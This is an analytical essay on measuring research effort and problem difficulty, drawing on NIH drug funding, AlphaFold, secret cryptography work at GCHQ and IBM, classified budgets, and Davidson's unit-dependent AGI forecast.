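Databases now let researchers trace far more papers than the teams of the 1960s could. Ekaterina Galkina Cleary and co-authors searched PubMed for papers on the 210 new drugs approved in the United States between 2010 and 2016, and on their biological targets, the molecules in the body that the drugs act on. They matched the papers to NIH grants and reported in 2018 that NIH had funded research behind all 210 drugs.

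Their follow-up, *Comparison of Research Spending on New Drug Approvals*, found NIH-funded research associated with 354 of the 356 drugs approved between 2010 and 2019. The searches returned 229,000 papers on the drugs themselves and 1.9 million on their targets. This is a very wide boundary for what to credit, since a paper on a target counts even if nobody who developed the drug read it.

A narrower rule gives almost the opposite answer for much the same drugs. *NIH funding for patents that contribute to market exclusivity of drugs* counted only the patents protecting the drugs from competition that cover NIH-funded inventions. It found such patents for 34 drugs, or 10.9% of those with an entry in the patent listings. Both figures are probably right, because NIH mostly pays for research done long before there is a drug to patent.

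Estimates of spending also depend on where the boundary is drawn. *Spending on Phased Clinical Development of Approved Drugs* links 387 drugs to $247.3 billion of NIH funding, of which $37.4 billion went to research on the drugs and the rest to research on their targets. That is about $97 million per drug counting only research on the drugs, and $639 million including research on their targets. These totals are higher than those of Cleary and co-authors, who left out antimicrobial drugs and any spending after a drug's first approval.

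The money paid for 321,023 "project years", which are not equivalent to researcher-years because each cost about $770,000, roughly the pay of seven graduates. The 387 drugs also had only 235 targets between them, so estimating the effort behind each drug separately and adding up the results would count the research on shared targets more than once.

A large spending total can include much that is not research, as it does for the COVID-19 vaccines made by Moderna and by BioNTech and Pfizer. These vaccines use mRNA, a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein. Hussain Lalani and co-authors (2023) estimated in the *BMJ* that the US government had spent $31.9 billion on them. Of this, $337 million was spent before the pandemic. After it began, $29.2 billion was spent on doses, $2.2 billion on clinical trials, and $108 million on manufacturing and laboratory research.

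Converted at the graduate wage, the whole sum equals more than 280,000 researcher-years. Without the purchases, it equals about 24,000, and the spending before the pandemic alone equals about 3,200. *If Left Unchecked* (Ramachandran, 2023) discusses what the public should get back for the billions it contributed. The largest figure is relevant to that question but is no use as a measure of research effort.

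American grants also cover only part of the history. *How Did We Get Here* traces the vaccines through 62 years of publicly funded research, beginning with the discovery of mRNA in 1961 and including work in France, Belgium, Poland and Germany. Much of this research had nothing to do with coronaviruses. Okuyama (2022), in *Nurturing Deep Tech to Solve Social Problems*, examined BioNTech's and Moderna's publications, patent applications and clinical trials. He concluded that years of work on other diseases and viruses had prepared both companies to move quickly. Developing the vaccines took less than a year or about 60 years, depending on where the count starts.

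### Three boundary rules

One way to set the boundary is a purpose rule, which counts only work that people did to solve the problem. For predicting protein structures, it counts the work of DeepMind's team and the other prediction groups.

Under the share rule, an estimator adds part of every contributing piece of work:

effort = direct work + s₁E₁ + s₂E₂ + …

where E is the total effort behind a contribution and s is the share of it that this problem should carry. The shares of all the problems that use a contribution should add up to 1.

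Under the necessity rule, an estimate includes all the work needed to supply what would have been missing if a contribution had never existed. If nobody had built the Protein Data Bank, DeepMind would have had to measure the structures itself, so all 136,000 researcher-years count.

To apply the share rule to AlphaFold, we have to guess the shares. The table counts 10% of the work on the Protein Data Bank, 1% of the work on machine learning and 0.001% of the work on chips.

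| Rule | Protein Data Bank | Machine learning | Chips | Total with direct work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5,400 |
| Share | 13,600 | 1,000 | 2 | 20,000 |
| Necessity | 136,000 | 100,000 | 220,000 | 460,000 |

General tools such as the computer are hard to credit under any of these rules. The purpose rule excludes the work of developing computers, because the people who did it were not trying to predict protein structures. That seems right for a tool with millions of other uses, but computers also made the problem much easier, which the earlier adjustment for better tools can account for.

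The share rule also gives a sensible result for computers, since AlphaFold used a tiny part of the world's computing and the rule adds only about two researcher-years to its total. It works badly for more specialised resources. *FAIR data for optical tweezers experiments* reports that 585,903 publications had used entries in the Protein Data Bank by 2021. If each use carried an equal share, AlphaFold's would be a quarter of a researcher-year, although it learned from nearly the whole archive. Each new use also shrinks the existing shares, so the estimated difficulty of a problem would keep falling long after people had solved it.

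Hindsight's staff ran into the same difficulty when they tried to calculate an index of the return on research, and they never produced one. More than 80% of the Events were used in more than one weapon system, so the staff would have had to divide the cost of each Event among all its users. They also thought that a system's improvement came from combining many advances, which made it hard to credit any one of them.

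Nearly every modern research problem depends on computer chips, so the necessity rule adds 220,000 researcher-years to each of them. Two problems that took 100 and 10,000 researcher-years of direct work would then differ by about 5% instead of by a factor of 100. The rule also has no natural stopping point, since AlphaFold could not have existed without Newton's laws either.

A milder version counts only the extra work people would have needed if they hadn't had the tool. Andrew Wiles could probably have proved Fermat's Last Theorem without a computer, so the computer would add little or nothing to his total. But no amount of work by hand would have replaced the computer for AlphaFold, and even in easier cases the estimator has to judge how the research would have gone without the tool.

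### One rule for open and solved problems

An estimator has to count effort on the open problem and on the solved problems in the reference class under the same rule. Suppose an open problem has received 5,000 researcher-years of work aimed at solving it. If we count the effort behind AlphaFold under the necessity rule, the open problem seems to have received about 1% of the effort it needs. If we count it under the purpose rule, as we did for the open problem, the open problem has received nearly as much effort as protein structure prediction took.

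The look-back period also has to be the same for solved and open problems. If the count for solved problems includes adjacent research from the 20 years before the solution, the count for the open problem should include adjacent research from the last 20 years.

Crediting this work is hard when a problem is still open, because nobody knows yet which fields will contribute to solving it. The tracing studies all started from a success and worked backwards. In 1994 a biologist could have named the Protein Data Bank as important for predicting protein structures, since some methods already used known structures as templates, but nobody could have named the machine translation research that produced attention twenty years later. AlphaFold uses attention to identify which parts of its input are relevant to one another. Few people in 2010 would have counted work on mRNA treatments for cancer as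 progress towards a coronavirus vaccine.

If an estimator uses a wide rule anyway, they count for solved problems all the adjacent work that turned out to matter, but for the open problem only the work people can already recognise as relevant. This makes the open problem look further from a solution than it is.

An estimator could try to correct for this by counting the open problem under the purpose rule and multiplying by the usual ratio between wide and narrow counts. The tracing studies give some idea of that ratio, assuming every event or article took the same amount of work. In Hindsight, 61% of the Events were aimed at a particular system's requirements, so the wide count is 1.6 times the narrow one. The ratio is 1.7 for Comroe and Dripps's articles, counting those with a clinical aim as the narrow group, and 3.3 for TRACES. It is 6.6 for NIH's spending on drugs and 85 for AlphaFold.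 Because the ratios vary this much, the correction would be little better than a guess.

The purpose rule is therefore the safest default, because people usually record their aims at the time, in grant applications and papers. An estimator can apply it to an open problem today and to a solved problem as it stood at any earlier date. The rule misses useful work, and sometimes the purpose is disputed, as it often is for AI alignment. It can also assign effort unhelpfully. The Navaho missile never entered service, but Hindsight's report calls it a prolific source of useful technology. The purpose rule would count all that work as effort on the Navaho and none of it as effort on the later missiles that benefited.

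When adjacent work is too important to ignore, the estimator can include the fields that specialists considered relevant before anyone had solved the problem. If biologists in 1994 had named only the Protein Data Bank, the estimate for protein structure prediction would be about 140,000 researcher-years instead of 460,000. For an open problem, the estimator could ask today's specialists which fields they consider relevant. This method takes far more research than the purpose rule, and specialists can name fields that turn out not to matter.

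## Secret and unpublished work

The purpose rule depends on people having recorded what they were trying to do, and an estimator can use only the records that outsiders can see. Public tallies miss classified research, work that companies keep from their competitors, and failed attempts that were never written up. They also miss some problems entirely, because the people working on them gave up and nobody put them on a list of open problems.

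How much secret and unpublished work an estimate misses depends on what the estimator counts. A university's payroll includes the years its staff spent on failed research, which a count of their papers misses. A company's accounts include its spending on secret research but usually don't show the topic. An abandoned problem is likely to be missing from any tally, because nobody thinks to look for it.

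### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

Public-key cryptography lets people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. The recipient gives out one key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and keeps a second key that decrypts it. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman proposed the idea publicly in 1976, and in April 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman described RSA, a practical way to do it.

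Researchers at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had discovered public-key cryptography before academic researchers did. One of them, Ellis, told the story in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, which GCHQ put online in December 1997. He had written it ten years earlier, according to Gutmann's *UK spooks invent RSA, DH in 1973* (1997), and died a few days before its release.

In the 1960s the armed forces struggled to manage the huge number of secret keys they needed. Everyone, including Ellis, thought it obvious that secure communication required a shared secret, so nobody had a reason to look for an alternative. Ellis changed his mind after reading a 1944 Bell Telephone report, whose unknown author suggested that the person receiving a phone call could add noise to the line and subtract it afterwards. An eavesdropper would hear only noise, although the two callers shared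 no secret. In bed one night, Ellis wondered whether the same could work for encrypted messages, and he proved within a few minutes that it was possible in principle. He wrote up the proof in January 1970.

Finding a practical method took nearly four more years, and several ideas turned out to have flaws. In November 1973 Clifford Cocks found a method that worked. The recipient multiplies two large prime numbers and sends the product, N. The sender turns the message into a number, raises it to the power N, divides by N and sends back the remainder. Anyone who knows the two primes can easily recover the message, but working them out from N is extremely hard. Cocks's method is a special case of RSA. Two months later Malcolm Williamson proposed a different scheme. He later devised a simpler way for two people to agree on a key, essentially the one Diffie and Hellman published.

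| Step | GCHQ's documents | Public documents |
|---|---|---|
| The idea that it can be done | January 1970 | June 1976 |
| A practical encryption method | November 1973 | April 1977 |
| The simpler way to agree on a key | August 1976 | November 1976 |

A tally made before December 1997 would have dated the practical method more than three years too late. It would also have counted only ten months between the idea and the method, whereas GCHQ took 46. The ten months are probably too few, because Diffie and Hellman must have worked on the idea before they presented it. If we guess that three people at GCHQ each spent a quarter of their time on the problem, the total comes to about three researcher-years. The problem therefore seems to have been fairly easy once somebody asked the question. Counting from the Bell report gives 29 years, but hardly anyone was looking for a solution for most of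 that time.

Ellis was writing about his own agency's achievements, so his account needs some support. Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* described the GCHQ papers as remarkable "if authentic and complete" and reported that Diffie accepted the claim of parallel invention. GCHQ released two of Ellis's 1970 papers in March 2016. The claim to the simpler key agreement is less secure. Ellis wrote that Williamson had thought of it long before he wrote it down, but Williamson's document dates from August 1976, after Diffie and Hellman's first paper. An estimator should use the dates of documents where they exist.

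### Differential cryptanalysis at IBM

IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard, or DES, after a bank asked for a way to protect messages from its cash machines. The US government adopted it in 1977 and published the whole method, but not the reasons for its design. Many people suspected a hidden weakness. In *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, Coppersmith (1994), one of the designers, explained what IBM had actually been hiding.

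The secret was an attack now called differential cryptanalysis. An attacker gets a machine to encrypt many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way. Both messages in a pair are combined with the same secret key, so the key cancels out when the attacker compares them. DES then passes the messages through small tables that turn six bits into four. For any given input difference, there are 32 possible pairs of inputs and 16 possible output differences, so a table that spread the differences evenly would produce each output difference from two pairs. For one actual table and input difference, eight pairs produce the same output difference. The attacker follows the most likely differences through all 16 rounds of encryption and, with enough pairs, can work out the key.

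IBM's team knew about this technique by 1974 and called it the "T attack". They designed the tables to resist it, so breaking DES this way takes about 160 trillion chosen messages, which Coppersmith considered infeasible. After talks with the National Security Agency (NSA), the American counterpart of GCHQ, they kept the technique secret because it worked against many other ciphers and the United States would have lost an advantage over other countries by publishing it.

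Academics found differential cryptanalysis much later. Bert den Boer used some of the ideas in 1988, Adi Shamir demonstrated an attack on a shortened version of DES in 1989 without explaining how it worked, and Sean Murphy published the method in 1990. Papers by Eli Biham and Shamir soon followed. A count based on published papers would therefore date the discovery to 1990, 16 years too late.

The tally would probably overstate the difficulty too. If the equivalent of ten outsiders worked full time on attacking ciphers such as DES from 1977 to 1990, which is a guess, finding the technique took 130 researcher-years. Coppersmith names ten developers, including himself. If they had all worked full time for three years, they would have put in 30 researcher-years, most of it on designing the cipher. Some of the knowledge may have come from NSA, which gave IBM technical advice, and nobody outside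 the agency can count its work.

Outsiders' failure to break DES was good evidence that DES was hard to break, since the designers had protected it against the best attack they knew. Their failure was much weaker evidence that that attack was hard to discover. The threshold model doesn't allow a small group to succeed where a larger one has failed, so the case also suggests that luck or ability mattered.

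Coppersmith wanted to dispel the suspicion of a hidden weakness, so he was not neutral. But outsiders had already worked out several of the design rules by studying the tables, which supports his account.

### Patents and classified budgets

Governments publish some figures on secret research. The US government can place a secrecy order on a patent application if it decides that disclosure would harm national security, and the inventor may then tell nobody about the invention. According to Patent Office counts in Aftergood's *Invention Secrecy Activity*, 6,471 orders were in effect at the end of the 2024 fiscal year. The office lifted 40 orders that year and imposed 356 new ones, compared with 45 new ones in 2020.

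Squires (2026) put new patent applications at about 475,000 in 2025, 2% more than in 2024, so roughly one application in 1,300 received a secrecy order in 2024. This ratio is a poor guide to the hidden share of research, because an internal report like Cocks's is counted only if somebody applies for a patent. The criteria for secrecy orders are also secret, and the latest readable list of sensitive topics dates from 1971 (Nestor, 2026, *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*). We therefore can't tell whether new orders rose eightfold because inventors produced more sensitive work or because officials widened the criteria.

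Budgets are more useful. The Department of Defense, now also called the Department of War, publishes a table of its research and development spending with a single line for classified programmes. The figures below come from its *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), and the last column shows how much larger total spending is than spending on named programmes.

| Fiscal year | All research and development | Classified programmes | Share | Total ÷ visible part |
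|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $143.3 billion | $35.3 billion | 25% | 1.33 |
| 2026 | $210.4 billion | $37.2 billion | 18% | 1.21 |
| 2027 (requested) | $343.7 billion | $58.7 billion | 17% | 1.21 |

The classified share of the budget fell after 2025 only because the unclassified part grew faster. The share also varies a lot by type of work. In the Army's 2025 figures, classified programmes received none of the money for basic research, 3% of that for applied research, 9% of that for advanced technology and 12% of that for early prototypes. An estimate of the effort spent on a fundamental mathematical problem can probably leave out the Army's secret spending, but an estimate for missile research needs to include it.

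The classified line is an imprecise measure of secret research. A programme with a public name can still keep its results secret, so the true share may be higher. But part of the military budget only passes through to other agencies. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pass-Through and Classified Spending* puts this part at $45.2 billion of the Department of the Air Force's $258 billion in 2025, counting all spending and not just research.

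Even less is public about research by the intelligence agencies. Their two main budgets came to about $109 billion in 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *ODNI Discloses $78.1B in FY2026 Intelligence Appropriations*. The government publishes only the totals, so outsiders can't tell how much pays for research. If research received 5% to 20%, a range chosen only for illustration, that would be $5 billion to $22 billion.

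### Company secrets and failed attempts

The best public record of company research is usually how much the firm spent. That figure includes secret work, but it can't be used to estimate the effort on a particular problem unless the firm breaks down its spending by topic. Estimates of unpublished safety work at AI companies have the same limitation.

Publication records give a rough idea of how many people a count of authors can miss. In the typical large laboratory that Shockley described, more than a third of the staff published nothing in four years. Someone who counted only its authors would have to multiply that count by at least 1.5 to get the number of staff, though some of those who published nothing probably helped colleagues with work that was published.

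The gap between known and total effort can be much larger when failed attempts go unreported. In Epoch AI's tests on the Erdős problems, successful attempts made up 2% of the cost, so if Epoch AI had announced only the solutions, outsiders would have had to multiply the cost of the successful attempts by nearly 50 to get the total. That figure comes from AI agents working on very hard problems, where failed attempts are cheap to start, so it is not a good estimate for human researchers.

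### Correcting for a hidden share

If a share s of all the work on a problem is hidden, then

true effort = public effort ÷ (1 − s)

The table applies this to the earlier example of an open problem with 10,000 researcher-years of visible effort and an upper bound of 1,000,000.

| Hidden share, s | True effort, researcher-years | Chance that the next researcher-year succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 1 in 46,000 |
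| 0.25 | 13,300 | 1 in 58,000 |
| 0.5 | 20,000 | 1 in 78,000 |
| 0.9 | 100,000 | 1 in 230,000 |

Suppose the estimate of public effort already has a tenfold range, from about 3,200 to 32,000. If half the work is hidden, the corrected figure of 20,000 still falls inside that range, but if nine-tenths is hidden, the corrected figure of 100,000 is three times the upper end. Unlike ordinary uncertainty, which runs in both directions, hidden work can only raise the total. The estimator should therefore move the whole range up, to between 6,300 and 63,000 if half the work is hidden, instead of just widening it.

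An error in s matters little when s is small but a lot when s is large. Changing s from 0.1 to 0.2 raises the estimate by about 12%, but changing it from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles the estimate. s may well have been that high for cryptography in the 1970s because, as Ellis explained, professional cryptographers normally worked in closed communities. The average share for defence research would not have helped anyone studying the field.

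Hidden work changes the comparison between an open problem and the solved problems in its reference class only if the hidden share differs between them. If the shares are equal, correcting for hidden work multiplies both totals by the same factor, and their ratio stays the same. If an open problem has visibly received 5,000 researcher-years and similar solved problems visibly took 10,000, the open problem seems halfway to a solution. But if half the work on the open problem is hidden and nine-tenths of the work on the solved ones was, the true figures are 10,000 and 100,000, so the open problem has received only a tenth of the effort the others took.

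The formula also treats all the work as one shared effort. A secret group can usually build on the public literature as well as its own results, but companies that hide their work from one another can't build on each other's. If there have been 10,000 researcher-years of public work and nine companies have each done another 10,000 in secret, the total is 100,000, but no researcher has had more than 20,000 to build on. Failure after all this work is therefore weaker evidence that a problem is hard than failure after 100,000 researcher-years of open work would be.

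### Putting limits on the hidden share

A budget can set an upper limit on hidden work. Suppose public work on a problem costs $100 million a year, and the estimator believes that at most 1% of the 2025 classified programmes line, or $353 million, goes to the same problem. Then s is at most 0.78, and true spending is at most 4.5 times the public figure. For a small field this limit is very loose, because even a tiny part of a large secret budget can exceed the field's entire public spending.

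Counting people can give a tighter limit. If 5,000 people have the training to work on a problem, 1,500 of them publish on it and 3,000 visibly do something else, at most 500 are left to work on it in secret. That makes s at most 500/2,000, or 0.25. The method fails if an agency trains its own specialists, or if people who publish also do secret work.

Declassification eventually allows a direct check, as it did for the Manhattan Project's staffing, but it can take decades. GCHQ revealed Cocks's method after 24 years, and Coppersmith described the T attack after 20. With similar delays, a secret solution found in 2010 would become public between 2030 and 2034. The typical delay is probably longer, since we know only about secrets that have come out. In 2024 the Patent Office lifted fewer than 1% of its secrecy orders, and at that rate lifting half would take more than a century.

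The hidden share also changes over time. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Black Budget Boom* cites an estimate that the Pentagon's classified funding for buying and developing weapons more than doubled in real terms between 1995 and 2010. Applying the 2010 share to the 1990s would probably overstate the secret work done then.

### Hidden failures and hidden solutions

Dividing by (1 − s) corrects for hidden work only if that work failed. Hidden failures make an open problem look easier than it is, because it has resisted more work than outsiders know. If someone has secretly solved the problem, outsiders keep counting failed effort against it and may conclude that it is extremely hard or even impossible.

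The log-uniform prior gives a rough estimate of how likely secret work is to have solved the problem. In the example, suppose a single secret group has matched the 10,000 public researcher-years and could read all the public work. The chance that it found a solution is about 15%, the same as for any one doubling of effort. If it has done 90,000 researcher-years, so that s is 0.9, the chance is 50%. An estimator who learns only that a lot of secret work exists can't tell whether to raise or lower the estimated difficulty.

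Some solutions are more likely to stay secret than others. A company with a working fusion plant would want to sell the electricity, but an agency that can read other countries' messages gains by keeping quiet. If a solution in the second case above would have had an 80% chance of becoming public by now, hearing nothing lowers the chance of a secret solution from 50% to 17%, and the correction for hidden failures becomes more reasonable.

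Whether a hidden solution counts depends on what a funder wants. Cocks showed in 1973 that the problem could be solved, but a funder who wants a solution everyone can use would count 1977 as the date, and GCHQ's earlier success did not bring that date forward.

Unreported failures make the solved problems in a reference class look easier than they were, and leaving out abandoned problems causes a similar error. Suppose a list contains 20 problems. People solved ten of them within 1,000 researcher-years each and are still working on the other ten after spending more than that on each. From this list, the chance of solving a problem within 1,000 researcher-years appears to be 50%. If people also gave up on ten unlisted problems after 1,000 researcher-years each, the true figure is 33%. Anyone who finds an abandoned problem should record it as unsolved at the point where work stopped, just as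 the Kaplan–Meier estimator treats an open conjecture as unsolved at the effort spent so far. Old grant applications and research proposals are a good place to look, because people wrote them before they knew which problems they would abandon.

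## How the choice of unit changes the estimated difficulty

After allowing for secret and abandoned work, an estimator still has to choose a unit for measuring effort. In calendar years, researchers have been trying to build artificial general intelligence for 70 years, counting from 1956. If we count researcher-years instead, and the total has grown by 11% a year, about 65% of the effort dates from the last ten years. If we count computing power that grows fivefold a year, 96% of it dates from the last two. These three measures of the same history can give very different estimates of the chance of success in the next decade.

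### The yearly chance of solution

Under the log-uniform prior, which gives every doubling of effort up to the upper bound y the same chance of containing the solution, the next unit of effort after z failed units has a chance of 1/(z × ln(y/z)). If the total is growing at a rate g, people will add about g × z units over the next year. Multiplying the two gives

yearly chance of solution = g / ln(y/z)

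Under the Pareto prior, Cotton-Barratt put the chance for one more unit at α/z, so the same step gives

yearly chance of solution = α × g

Both are good approximations when g is small. For larger g, ln(1 + g) should replace g in the log-uniform formula, and the Pareto chance becomes 1 − (1 + g)^(−α).

Here g is the growth rate of cumulative effort, which can differ from the growth rate of yearly effort. A field that has employed 1,000 researchers for 50 years has no growth in staff, but its total of 50,000 researcher-years grows by 2% next year. If the upper bound is 100 times the total, the chance of solving the problem next year is 0.4%. If 5,000 researchers work on it next year instead, the total grows by 10% and the chance rises to 2.1%.

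### What cancels

A change of unit can affect the log-uniform result only by changing the growth rate or the ratio y/z. Suppose the total so far, z, is 10,000 researcher-years and the upper bound, y, is 1,000,000. At a constant $200,000 per researcher-year, these become $2 billion and $200 billion. The bound is still 100 times the total, and the total grows just as fast, so the yearly chance is the same. Counting every half-time researcher as full-time also leaves the yearly chance unchanged if it doubles both z and y.

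Raising z and y to the same fixed power also leaves the yearly chance unchanged. Suppose the estimator takes the square root of all effort totals to allow for duplicated work. Then z falls from 10,000 to 100 and y from 1,000,000 to 1,000. Total effort now grows at about 5% a year instead of 10%, but the bound is only 10 times the effort so far instead of 100 times, so the yearly chance stays at 2.1%. Duplication halved this chance in the earlier calculation because the bound there stayed at 100 times the adjusted effort. Keeping it there means assuming the problem could take up to 10,000 times the work already done, measured in the original unit.

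With a Pareto prior, raising effort to a power λ divides α by λ, so α × g is also unchanged, provided the estimator calculates α in the adjusted unit. Real corrections for duplication are rarely a single power of total effort, because they depend on how many people worked at the same time. They reduce the measured effort of a fast project like Apollo more than that of a slow one, so the reference class and the open problem no longer change by the same power.

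### What does not cancel

If the conversion factor between two units changes over time, effort grows at a different rate in each. Davidson assumed that the largest AI training run used $1 of computing in 1956 and about $4.6 million in 2020, while the price of a calculation fell by a factor of 100 billion. On these figures, effort grew by an average of 27% a year in dollars and 89% a year in calculations. If the upper bound on the effort required is the same multiple of past effort in both units, the yearly chance of solution is 2.7 times as high in calculations as in dollars.

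The choice of start date doesn't cancel out either. A count of calendar years grows by one each year, so its growth rate is 1 divided by the number of years so far. For AI, that is 1.4% if we start in 1956 and 3.8% if we start in 2000. The start date matters much less for researcher-years. In a field growing by 11% a year, leaving out everything before 2000 removes less than 7% of the total and raises the total's growth rate only from 11% to about 12%.

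An estimator can also count work from adjacent fields toward the open problem but not toward the solved problems used to set the upper bound. Suppose this raises z from 10,000 to 100,000 while the upper bound stays at 1,000,000. If z still grows by 10% a year, the estimated yearly chance of a solution doubles to 4.1%, although nobody has learned anything about the problem. Counting adjacent work for the solved problems too would probably have raised the upper bound.

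### Why each unit needs its own upper bound

Setting the upper bound at 1,000 times past effort might seem cautious, whatever the unit. The table shows what this bound implies for AI over the next ten years. It uses fivefold yearly growth in computing, a round figure close to the recent growth of the largest training runs.

| Unit of effort | Growth of the total in ten years | Chance of success within ten years | Time until effort reaches the bound |
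|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years, 70 so far | 1.14-fold | 2% | About 70,000 years |
| Researcher-years, growing 11% a year | 2.8-fold | 15% | 66 years |
| Computing power, growing fivefold a year | 9.8 million-fold | 100% | 4.3 years |

When effort is measured in computing power, it passes the upper bound in little more than four years, and the log-uniform prior allows no chance of failure after that, solely because of the bound. When effort is measured in calendar years, a bound set at the same multiple allows for 70,000 more years of failure. These results are incompatible, so the estimator has to work out what a bound means in each unit.

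One way is to choose the bound in the unit with the best evidence and convert it to the other units. If we trust the researcher-year bound and expect growth of 11% a year to continue, people will solve the problem within 66 years. That puts the calendar-time bound at about 136 years from the start. The bound in computing power would be 10^46 times the effort so far, but fivefold growth a year can't last that long. The chance of success within ten years is now 20% in calendar years and 15% in the other two units.

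Under a log-uniform prior, researcher-years and computing power give the same estimate if both grow exponentially, because one is then a fixed power of the other. Under that growth, a log-uniform prior on researcher-years makes the solution equally likely to come in each of the next 66 years, while a log-uniform prior on calendar years makes it more likely to come in the earlier ones.

### Counting more past effort

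If z units of effort have failed to solve a problem, a log-uniform prior with upper bound y puts the median difficulty at √(zy). With 10,000 researcher-years spent and a bound of 1,000,000, the median is 100,000, or ten times the effort to date. Suppose newly opened archives show that the true effort was 40,000 researcher-years. With the same bound, the median rises to 200,000, which is only five times the effort to date. The problem now looks harder in absolute terms but closer to a solution relative to the effort already spent.

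The median estimate of the work remaining rises too, from 90,000 researcher-years to 160,000. It keeps rising with the count of past effort until that count reaches a quarter of the upper bound, then falls.

The effect on the yearly chance depends on when people did the extra work, so an estimator needs the dates of any missing effort as well as its size. If the archives show that people are also doing four times as much work now, the total still grows by 10% a year and the chance rises from 2.1% to 3.0%. If all the extra work is old and people will add only 1,000 researcher-years next year, the chance falls to 0.8%.

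### Davidson's forecast of general AI

In March 2021 Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation, published Davidson's forecast of artificial general intelligence (AGI). He ran essentially the same model in three units, which makes it a good historical demonstration. After n failed trials, the chance for the next one is

1 / (1/p + n/v)

where p is the first-trial probability and v is the number of "virtual successes", which sets how strongly failures lower the estimate. The calendar-year version described earlier has p = 1/300 and v = 1. Once n is very large, the formula turns into the Pareto one with α = v.

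Davidson needed a different first-trial probability for each unit for much the same reason that the log-uniform prior needs a new bound. Laplace's rule of succession gives the first trial a 50% chance of success whatever the trial's size, so its forecasts depend on the unit. In 1956, it would have given researchers a 91% chance of building AGI within ten years using one-year trials, 83% using two-year trials, and 99% using one-month trials. Davidson instead fixed the chance of success over a long period and used it to calculate the first-trial probability for trials of any size.

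His researcher-year trial is a 1% increase in the total researcher-years so far. He derived it from Jones's growth model by assuming that φ is below 1 and that every 1% rise in the level of AI technology has the same unknown chance of producing AGI. When φ is below 1, that level rises as a fixed power of total researcher-years. With φ at 0.5, for instance, 1% more researcher-years raises the level by about 2%.

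He set the first-trial probability so that the researcher-year version matched the calendar version for a field growing by 4.3% a year, the average for American research. AI papers had grown by about 11% a year for two decades, so he used that rate for AI researchers. On a logarithmic scale, this is 2.5 times as fast as the average. The 64 years to the end of 2020 then count as 159 years of average growth, and the 16 years to the end of 2036 count as 40. The chance of AGI by then is 40/(300 + 159 + 40), or 8%, compared with 4% in calendar years. His sources for the growth rate ranged from 3% to 21%, which would give a chance of 3% to 11%.

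For computing power, a trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount of computing anyone has used to develop one AI system. Davidson would have preferred to use the total for all AI research, but that is harder to measure. He treated one doubling of researcher-years as worth five doublings of computing power. He based this ratio on an image recognition test, on which better algorithms cut the computing needed 44-fold in seven years while researcher-years roughly doubled.

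| Trial | Low | Central | High | High, with a late start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computing in the largest run | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The 15% for computing power comes only partly from the change of unit. The method just described gives 7% if the largest run in 2036 costs $100 million and 13% if it costs $100 billion. The central estimate also averages in higher figures from three methods based on guesses about the computing done by human brains or by evolution.

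One of these was a log-uniform prior that ran from 10^21 calculations, enough to imitate a human brain for two weeks, to 10^41, a colleague's estimate for repeating evolution. It reserved a 20% chance for anything higher. This prior gave 15% for the cheaper run and 29% for the more expensive one. To get his first method's 7% from a simple log-uniform prior, the upper bound would have to be about 10^48 times the 3 × 10^23 calculations used for GPT-3, the largest model he considered. Someone thinking directly about computing power would not choose such a high bound. His first method applied a belief about calendar years to computing, where it fits poorly.

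His inputs are also dated. If the largest training run kept growing 4.4-fold a year from 2020, then around the end of 2025 it passed the size he assumed for 2036 in his cheaper case.

### Start dates and weights

Davidson's results for calendar-year trials show how much the start date matters at different first-trial probabilities. The table gives the chance of AGI by the end of 2036.

| Start of the count | First-trial probability of 1/100 | 1/300 | 1/1,000 |
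|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 12% | 4.8% | 1.5% |
| 1956 | 8.9% | 4.2% | 1.5% |
| 1945 | 8.4% | 4.1% | 1.5% |
| 1650 | 3.3% | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| 5000 BC | 0.22% | 0.22% | 0.20% |

A count of past effort could start in 1945, with the first digital computer, or around 1650, when philosophers began trying to represent reasoning with symbols. It could arguably start in 5000 BC, because people have always tried to automate their work. A year of work then was worth far less than one now, so Davidson weighted early years by population, economic growth or technological progress. The nearly 7,000 years since 5000 BC then counted as only 139 to 220 trials. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, this raised the estimate from 0.22% to about 3%.

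Starting in 2000 raises his central estimate for researcher-years from 8% to 10%, and his high one from 15% to 25%. As noted earlier, start dates hardly affect researcher-years in the log-uniform formula, because that estimate depends only on the total. His model counts percentage increases, so the start date matters more. Research before 2000 was only about an eighth of the total by 2020, but it accounts for 44 of the 64 years of trials.

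Davidson considered the more obvious trial, a single researcher-year, but rejected it. If the number of researchers grows exponentially, the yearly chance of success settles at a constant level and stays there even after 1,000 years of failure, which he thought unreasonable. The Pareto formula, α × g, also gives a constant yearly chance, and the log-uniform chance even rises as effort approaches the bound. His criticism is fair for both, though no field could grow by 11% a year for 1,000 years. Over decades the difference is modest. For example, in his central researcher-year case, the yearly chance fell from 0.8% in 1956 to 0.5% in 2020.

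An estimator who can't decide between units can give each a weight, but the weights should change as failures accumulate. In one test, Davidson gave equal weight to calendar years and to an optimistic version of the computing trials. Success by 2020 was much more likely under the optimistic version, so 64 years of failure cut its weight from 50% to 23%, and the combined estimate fell from 13% to 8.3%. For his overall forecast, he started with 30% on each of the three units and 10% on AGI being impossible, and arrived at 8%, with a range from 1% to 18%.

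### Objections to the first-trial probability

Davidson based his first-trial probability on four reference classes and gave most weight to ambitious technologies. His 11 examples of these took a median of 75 years, and from this class he drew a conservative estimate of 1/300 and an optimistic one of 1/50. He got a figure below 1/130 from developments that transformed work and society, and 1/170 from mathematical conjectures. He called all these arguments weak and thought others could reasonably differ by a factor of three or more. The results by start date show that a change of that size matters about as much as the choice of unit.

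Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an illustrated guide to the forecast, likewise counts the choice of reference classes among the most important parts of the framework. (It gives his first-trial probability as 4%, but that is his estimate for 2036. The first-trial probability is 1/300, or 0.3%.)

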